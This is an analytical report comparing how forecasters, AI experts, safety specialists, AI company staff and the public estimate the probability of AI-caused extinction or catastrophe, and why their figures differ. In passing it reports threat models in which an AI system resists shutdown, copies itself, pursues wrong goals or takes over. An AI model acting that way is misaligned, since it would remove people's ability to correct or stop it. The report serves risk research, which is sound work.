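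Both groups gave extinction a much lower probability than catastrophe, and the team summaries help explain why. Sceptics argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from hunting them down. Worried participants replied that a hostile system could use many means, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They added that such a system might attack first to stop people from shutting it down.

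The ESPAI's direct question includes disempowerment without mass deaths, but neither of the tournament's questions does. The argument about remote places does not apply to this kind of disempowerment. The AI experts' 3% is therefore easy to reconcile with the ESPAI's 5%, since a person could put 3% on extinction by 2100 and 2% on permanent disempowerment without extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38% would fit the ESPAI's 5% only if they considered disempowerment without extinction about 12 times as likely as extinction.

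The experts' answer suggests that the 5% figure is not just a result of people rushing through a survey. But these experts were an unusual group. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who joined such an odd project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

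### Risk from AI and risk from all causes

Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the probability of catastrophe and extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and disease. People who quote the results often confuse these figures with the ones for AI alone.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
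| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites the tournament for a roughly 3% risk of human extinction from AI this century. That was the median estimate of 29 AI experts. The superforecasters, who made up more than half of the participants, gave about an eighth of that, so quoting only one group is misleading. Quoting the experts' 6% as the risk from AI would double their estimate.

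A similar confusion may affect one of the tournament's better-known findings. After the tournament ended, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their probability of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. But the follow-up question, as she quotes it, asked for "the probability of human extinction" and did not name AI as the cause. The new answers of 1% and 6% match the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause. If participants read the question literally, assuming AGI may have raised their estimates much less than these figures suggest, or not at all.

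### Why months of argument changed little

The institute offered prizes for persuasive reasons, but four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. Suppose a forecaster who says 0.4% learns that an equally careful colleague says 3%. Each estimate is some evidence against the other, so the two should move closer together after several exchanges.

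Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were instead looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome was too distant for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. The second finding is stronger evidence, because the first also fits a sincere belief that AI is safe until it far exceeds human abilities. Someone who believes that would agree with the sceptics about the next few years and disagree about 2100.

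The tournament's format may also have made it harder for participants to change each other's minds. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalls that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He had about a dozen teammates, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant says he has often changed his mind in conversation but doubts he ever has in a comment thread.

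### A debate between sceptics and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up with fewer people and more discussion. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts. Participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

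According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, these figures are weak evidence of what superforecasters or experts typically believe. The remaining gap weakens the idea that the first tournament failed to produce agreement only because of slow comment threads. Misunderstanding is probably not the explanation either, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

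The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants. The sceptics said such demonstrations would influence them more than theoretical arguments would.

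Both sides also thought powerful AI was likely to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. The sceptics spread that probability over centuries because they assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group put most of it before 2100, reasoning that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents.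 Asking only about the period before 2100 therefore makes the two groups' views of AI look further apart than they are.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project surveys the same people every month, so it can track individual forecasters over time, unlike the ESPAI, which draws a new sample for each survey. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make precise, falsifiable forecasts. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

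Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI. It used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, more than 10% of people dying within five years. Respondents gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians.

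| AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each column assumes one pace of progress, so an overall forecast has to weight the two by how likely each pace is. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100 and gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% would put the risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. The panel probably gave the rapid scenario less than a 20% chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039, under a definition of AGI that excludes physical work.

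Even the newer panel's 10% for rapid progress is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament without assuming any particular speed of progress. AI advanced quickly over the next four years, so events are unlikely to have reassured experts. A likelier reason is that the newer panel is broader than the group of 30 AI experts who answered in the tournament, which suggests how much an expert median depends on who is recruited.

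The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, their median for 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated each person's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median ratio was about two-thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. A forecaster who put AI risk at 2% in the slow scenario, and whose ratio was 30%, would have a total of about 6.7%. That leaves nearly 5% for other causes, about the same as under rapid progress. AI's share seems to be larger under rapid progress because the estimated risk from AI is higher, while the risk from other causes is about the same.

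It is hard to separate AI from other causes of catastrophe. Some forecasters argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. If terrorists used an AI system to help design a virus, for example, two people could agree on the probability of the pandemic but disagree about whether AI had caused it.

Superforecasters gave higher probabilities than experts for smaller disasters. The panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimates were 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The superforecasters' low estimates for extinction therefore do not come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

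In answers published in June 2026, 57.5% of the same panel's experts and 69.8% of its superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. Experts and superforecasters also expected a larger impact, good or bad, than they had in mid-2025. On a ten-point scale of technologies' importance, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8, the average rating for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

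The panel expected both greater benefits and greater risk if AI progress is rapid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress. The experts also expected about 1.1 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under rapid progress. Someone deciding whether to hurry or delay AI would have to weigh these gains against a risk of catastrophe that is five times as high under rapid progress.

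### The Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

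They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes no additional measures against AI's risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumes that organisations and governments make sensible, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the mean probability of the worst level, "catastrophic", for five of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
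| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 were still at 5% or more.

These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, where AI experts gave a median probability of 0.35% to a catastrophe by 2030. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The financial threshold is especially low. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecasts for cybercrime losses reported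 to the FBI rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $46 billion in 2031, even with slow AI progress. A respondent who added up several years of these losses and attributed most of them to AI could predict a catastrophe without expecting any deaths.

The Delphi figures are means, while the tournament reported medians. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

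MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the probabilities together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but if all 18 described the same disaster, it would be 10%. The categories overlap a great deal. For example, an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would fit two of those in the table. Nobody asked the experts for an overall probability.

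The team's main conclusion is that such risks would be "intolerable" under many risk-management frameworks and would probably require action to reduce them. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, compares AI with nuclear power and aviation, where he says people would not accept a 10% chance of catastrophe. The comparison is fair for a million deaths but much less so for a $100 billion loss, and the published percentages combine the two. It may still hold even if only a tenth of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities concerned a million deaths or more, because that would be about a 2% chance within five years, which few people would accept from a power station. The team describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold.

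### Whose numbers deserve weight

Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them, including four about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
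| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Across all resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast change in whatever they study, which would explain why they beat the superforecasters on AI but not on climate technology. The typical individual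 in either group did no better than a formula that projected no change.

More recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares several groups' predictions with actual progress over the past 18 months. In August 2025 Todd, who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel's. By September 2026 the score was 94%. Superforecasters again underestimated progress more than any other group except the general public.

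Todd also reports that the median researcher in the 2024 wave of the ESPAI expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers whose median estimate was 5% are therefore not reliable forecasters of AI progress either.

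How much faster AI progress should raise a forecaster's probability of extinction depends on why that probability was low. The sceptics in the 2023 debate already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Even if all of their 0.12% probability of extinction depended on its arrival, becoming certain of it would raise the figure only to 0.12/0.9, or 0.13%. They were optimistic mainly because of what they expected powerful AI to do. Faster progress could still matter if it persuaded them that AI will displace humans in this century rather than in 2450, because some of the harm they expected over the next thousand years would then occur before 2100.

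The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so that accuracy gives no reason to favor either the high or the low estimates. More questions resolve in 2030. One of them, another question about AI progress, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts gave it 9%.

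Reciprocal scores seem to be only weak evidence for the sceptics' view. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. There were only five such experts, and nobody has established that people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting the distant future. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at guessing other superforecasters' answers. They are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so this may reflect familiarity rather than skill.

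No track record separates the two groups, so an outsider has little reason to ignore either. Averaging the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% gives about 1.7% for extinction by 2100, close to the 1.9% that Hadshar quotes from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Weighting the superforecasters three times as heavily as the experts still gives about 1%. A much lower estimate would require being nearly sure that the experts' higher number is uninformative, and the record on AI progress makes that harder to believe than it was in 2022.

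## Safety specialists, AI company staff and the public

In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting about threats to humanity's survival gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, five times the ESPAI's 5%. In September, several people at AI companies publicly put the probability of extinction alone at 10% or more.

The published figures for safety specialists, company staff and the public can be compared with the ESPAI's only if the questions described roughly the same event over a similar period, used a similar answer format, and went to people chosen in a similar way. All of these figures differ from the ESPAI's in at least one of these respects, and nearly all differ in how respondents were chosen.

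### Attendees of a 2026 summit

The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The mean answer was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 people answered 70% or more.

The question resembles the 100-year version of the ESPAI's direct question, but two differences could raise the answers. It doesn't name AI as the cause, so it covers nuclear war and pandemics unrelated to AI. It also includes permanent disempowerment that isn't severe.

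The lack of a specified cause probably explains only part of the gap. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts considered extinction from any cause twice as likely as extinction from AI. If the same ratio applied to the summit's attendees, AI would account for about 12 of their 25 percentage points, more than double the ESPAI's median.

Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One excluded futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad.

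A safety researcher who discussed the results online put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would have a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction within 300 years. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of extinction.

Who was asked affected the answers more than how the question was worded. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, so no attendee gave a lower probability than the median ESPAI respondent. In the ESPAI's any-cause group, about a quarter answered 1% or less. If the 59 attendees had been drawn at random from that group, the chance that none would answer 1% or less would be about 0.75⁵⁹, or 1 in 24 million.

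The organisers acknowledge that most people who work on existential risk have already decided that it deserves their attention. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos.

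The memos probably had little effect on the risk estimates, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The invitations are a bigger problem, because a researcher who studied the arguments for a year and settled on 0.5% would probably have gone to work on something else, and the organisers would have had no reason to invite her. The 25% figure is a fair description of what this group of specialists believed, but it can't show what people in general would conclude if they studied the subject as closely.

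The median attendee gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033. AGI here means AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Attendees who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

### Safety researchers in 2021

Specialists also gave high probabilities before ChatGPT. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. Around the same time, another team surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations.

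| Survey | Event | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 people | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research | None | 20% | 30% |
| 44 people | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted | None | 30% | 40% |
| 75 people | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
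| 75 people | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 50 years | 5% | 12% |

None of these events matches the ESPAI's. A comfortable civilisation that permanently missed most of what it could have achieved would count in both surveys, even if nobody had died or lost power.

With no time limit, the median in the 75-person survey was 10%, compared with 30% in the other survey. The 75-person survey should have produced the higher numbers, because its definition included harm from people misusing AI as well as from AI that didn't do what people wanted.

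MIRI's staff were much more pessimistic than everyone else, with a mean of 80% on the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted. They made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in the smaller survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the larger one. But removing those five would lower the smaller survey's mean only from 40% to about 35%, so most of the difference between the surveys must come from something else.

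The answer format is a plausible explanation for the difference. The 44 people wrote in their own number, while the 75 chose from a list that started at 0.0001% and offered 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. So many small options suggest that small answers are normal, as examples like lightning deaths may have done in the "1 in X" experiment. Nobody tested this by giving both formats to the same group, and the people and the wording also differed.

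The MIRI researcher had overestimated how worried safety researchers were. He had predicted that at least 80% of those at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his question about too little safety research. Of the 19 respondents who best fitted that description, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10%.

Specialists' median estimates in 2021 ranged from 5% to 30%, depending on the event, the deadline, the format and the mix of employers. The 2026 figure of 25% can't be read as a rise or a fall from any of them.

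### Forecasters who follow AI closely

A much larger group answered a question closer to the ESPAI's in a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its monthly newsletter, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. About 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

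Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Their forecasts used the ESPAI's definition of HLMI, and the outcome was close to the worst of the five outcomes in the ESPAI's question.

The right comparison is therefore with the 38% of ESPAI respondents who put at least 10% on that category in 2023, rather than with the 5% median. About twice that share of the forecasters put more than 10% on it, which is a slightly stricter test. Since the wording was similar, most of the difference probably comes from who answered. People who subscribe to a newsletter about AI's progress and risks, and volunteer to forecast them, are unlikely to think the subject is overblown. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, compared with 2047 in the ESPAI's combined forecast.

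These forecasters predicted short-run AI progress well, unlike most of the groups in the forecasting tournaments. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

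That record is a reason to take their forecasts of benchmark scores seriously. It is a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of extinction, because they did noticeably worse at forecasting AI's effects on the world, and extinction would be such an effect.

### Statements by AI company staff

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that the risk from present models is low, but that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself (Fox Business, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill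 all humans'*).

Other estimates soon appeared alongside Hubinger's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists older ones by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports an estimate by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Others warned of disaster without giving a number. Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes one of them, Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) includes a post by another, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI.

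| Person | Event | Time limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Human extinction from AI | None reported | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction from AI | None reported | 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% |
| Paul Christiano | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "The very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
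| Jason Wolfe | Literal extinction | None reported | Says he doesn't know |

Hubinger's estimate may be more pessimistic than Amodei's 25%, although Amodei's looks the most alarming in the table. Amodei's is the chance of things going really badly, which could happen in many ways that leave people alive, while Hubinger's covers only ten years. Reporters also use the same number for different events. Axios gives Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives it as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe".

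The comparison with the ESPAI has a similar problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, called the 2022 survey's 10% median for loss of control "close to" Hubinger's figure. The numbers are close, but Hubinger's is for literal extinction within ten years, while the ESPAI's includes disempowerment and has no deadline. Suppose a researcher answered 10% to the ESPAI, thought half of that was literal extinction, and thought a fifth of the extinction risk fell within the next ten years. Her probability for Hubinger's event would be 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%, less than a tenth of his.

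Anyone who puts the probability of extinction within a decade above 10% must also give more than 10% on the ESPAI's any-cause question, which covers that event and many others. Hubinger would therefore be in the upper half of the ESPAI's respondents, but not necessarily near the top, because 47% of the any-cause group answered 10% or more.

It is also unclear how literally to take some of these numbers. Axios points out that inside a lab, a 10% probability of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

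### Why volunteered statements do not reveal a typical view

Some of the staff who spoke up also described their colleagues' views. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the concern "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Both are well placed to know what the people around them think, but neither cited a survey of staff, and people who work on safety mostly talk to each other.

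The public statements can't supply the missing survey, because very different workforces could produce the same ones. Imagine that frontier companies employ 5,000 researchers:

- In one case, 500 of them put the risk at 20% and the rest at 1%. One in fifty of the worried group speaks publicly, and nobody else bothers to.
- In the other case, all 5,000 put the risk at 20%, and one in five hundred speaks.

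Outsiders hear ten people say 20% in both cases. The median is 1% in one workforce and 20% in the other.

The public collections of statements were also selective by design. Zeteo gathered nine people who had warned about AI. Nanda's estimate comes from a set of video testimonials that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected so that worried people could share their concerns directly with the public. A researcher who puts the risk at 0.5% had no reason to take part. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that many serious researchers give far lower figures than Hubinger's.

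The statements were also not independent of one another. Most of the September posts were replies to Coxon or Hubinger, written within about three days. Lichtenberg explains this with the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so it is no reason to dismiss Coxon. But it makes the number of people repeating a warning a poor measure of how many reached that view on their own.

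The attention each warning received is an even poorer measure of researchers' opinions. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Researchers' opinions can't have changed that much in seven months. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to growing public anger about data centres.

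So many people may have spoken at once because of a cascade, or because researchers who had been worried for years felt free to say so once a colleague had gone first. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the probabilities they give in public could be lower than the ones they believe, even if those who speak publicly are more worried as a group than their colleagues.

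Evidence from 2021 is mixed on whether people tone down the probabilities they give publicly. The MIRI researcher's anonymous survey produced higher numbers than most of about 15 earlier estimates, many of them by named people at the same organisations. But three other anonymous surveys had produced lower numbers than his.

Critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful before selling shares to the public. That motive might explain a company's press release, but it is a poor explanation for why Coxon resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

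The statements show that some of the people responsible for making AI safe consider extinction a serious possibility and, in Hubinger's words, "do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Finding the typical view would require an anonymous survey of each company's whole technical staff, using the ESPAI's wording. The 2023 ESPAI's median for industry can't replace such a survey, because it isn't limited to frontier companies and is three years old.

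### The public

Pollsters usually ask the public to choose from categories, such as "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" and "not at all likely", rather than give a percentage. Categories are easy to answer and good for tracking changes in opinion, but researchers can't convert the answers into a median probability.

Poll answers such as "not very likely" can't be reliably converted into probabilities. Suppose 15% of adults say extinction from AI is very likely, 30% somewhat likely, 35% not very likely and 20% not at all likely. The median respondent chose "not very likely", which could mean one in ten thousand or 30%. If an analyst assigns the four labels probabilities of 80%, 50%, 20% and 0%, the mean is 34%. With 30%, 10%, 1% and 0%, it is about 8%. The poll gives no basis for preferring either set.

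People also use the labels differently. One respondent may call a 10% chance of extinction "somewhat likely" because 10% seems shockingly high, while another calls a 20% chance "not very likely" because extinction probably won't happen. The poll would then record the second respondent as less worried. A pollster could measure these differences by asking a random subset of respondents for both a label and a number, although the number would still depend on the answer format, as the "1 in X" experiment showed.

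Questions about concern are an even less direct measure of the probability people assign. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so a parent who gives extinction a 1% chance can still be very concerned.

General hostility to AI isn't evidence of how likely people think extinction is either, because someone can be hostile to AI without ever having thought about extinction. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their area.

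According to Epoch AI, about 0.6% of Americans asked in 2025 to describe the country's most important problem in their own words mentioned computers or technological advancement. Its forecasters had expected 2%. As with the University College London survey of researchers, a low share doesn't mean that people consider the danger small. The figure also predates the events of September 2026.

Respondents in the Harvard event study chose from ranges of probability rather than vague labels. Their question was closer to the ESPAI's, in the event it described and its lack of a deadline, than any other put to people outside the research community. The median answer was 40–60%, but the audience was self-selected and doesn't represent the public. The ranges may also have raised the answers, since a person with no idea might well be more likely to pick a range around 50% than someone who had to think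 of a number to type.

### Language models

Kauk's study questioned 241 language models using the ESPAI's exact wording, and their answers centred on 10%. Counting these as 241 further opinions would be a mistake, because the models probably learned from much of the same text and so share errors that averaging does not remove. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 241 is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones, since 241 / (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2. Even that would add little to the surveys' evidence if the models had learned their answer from the surveys.
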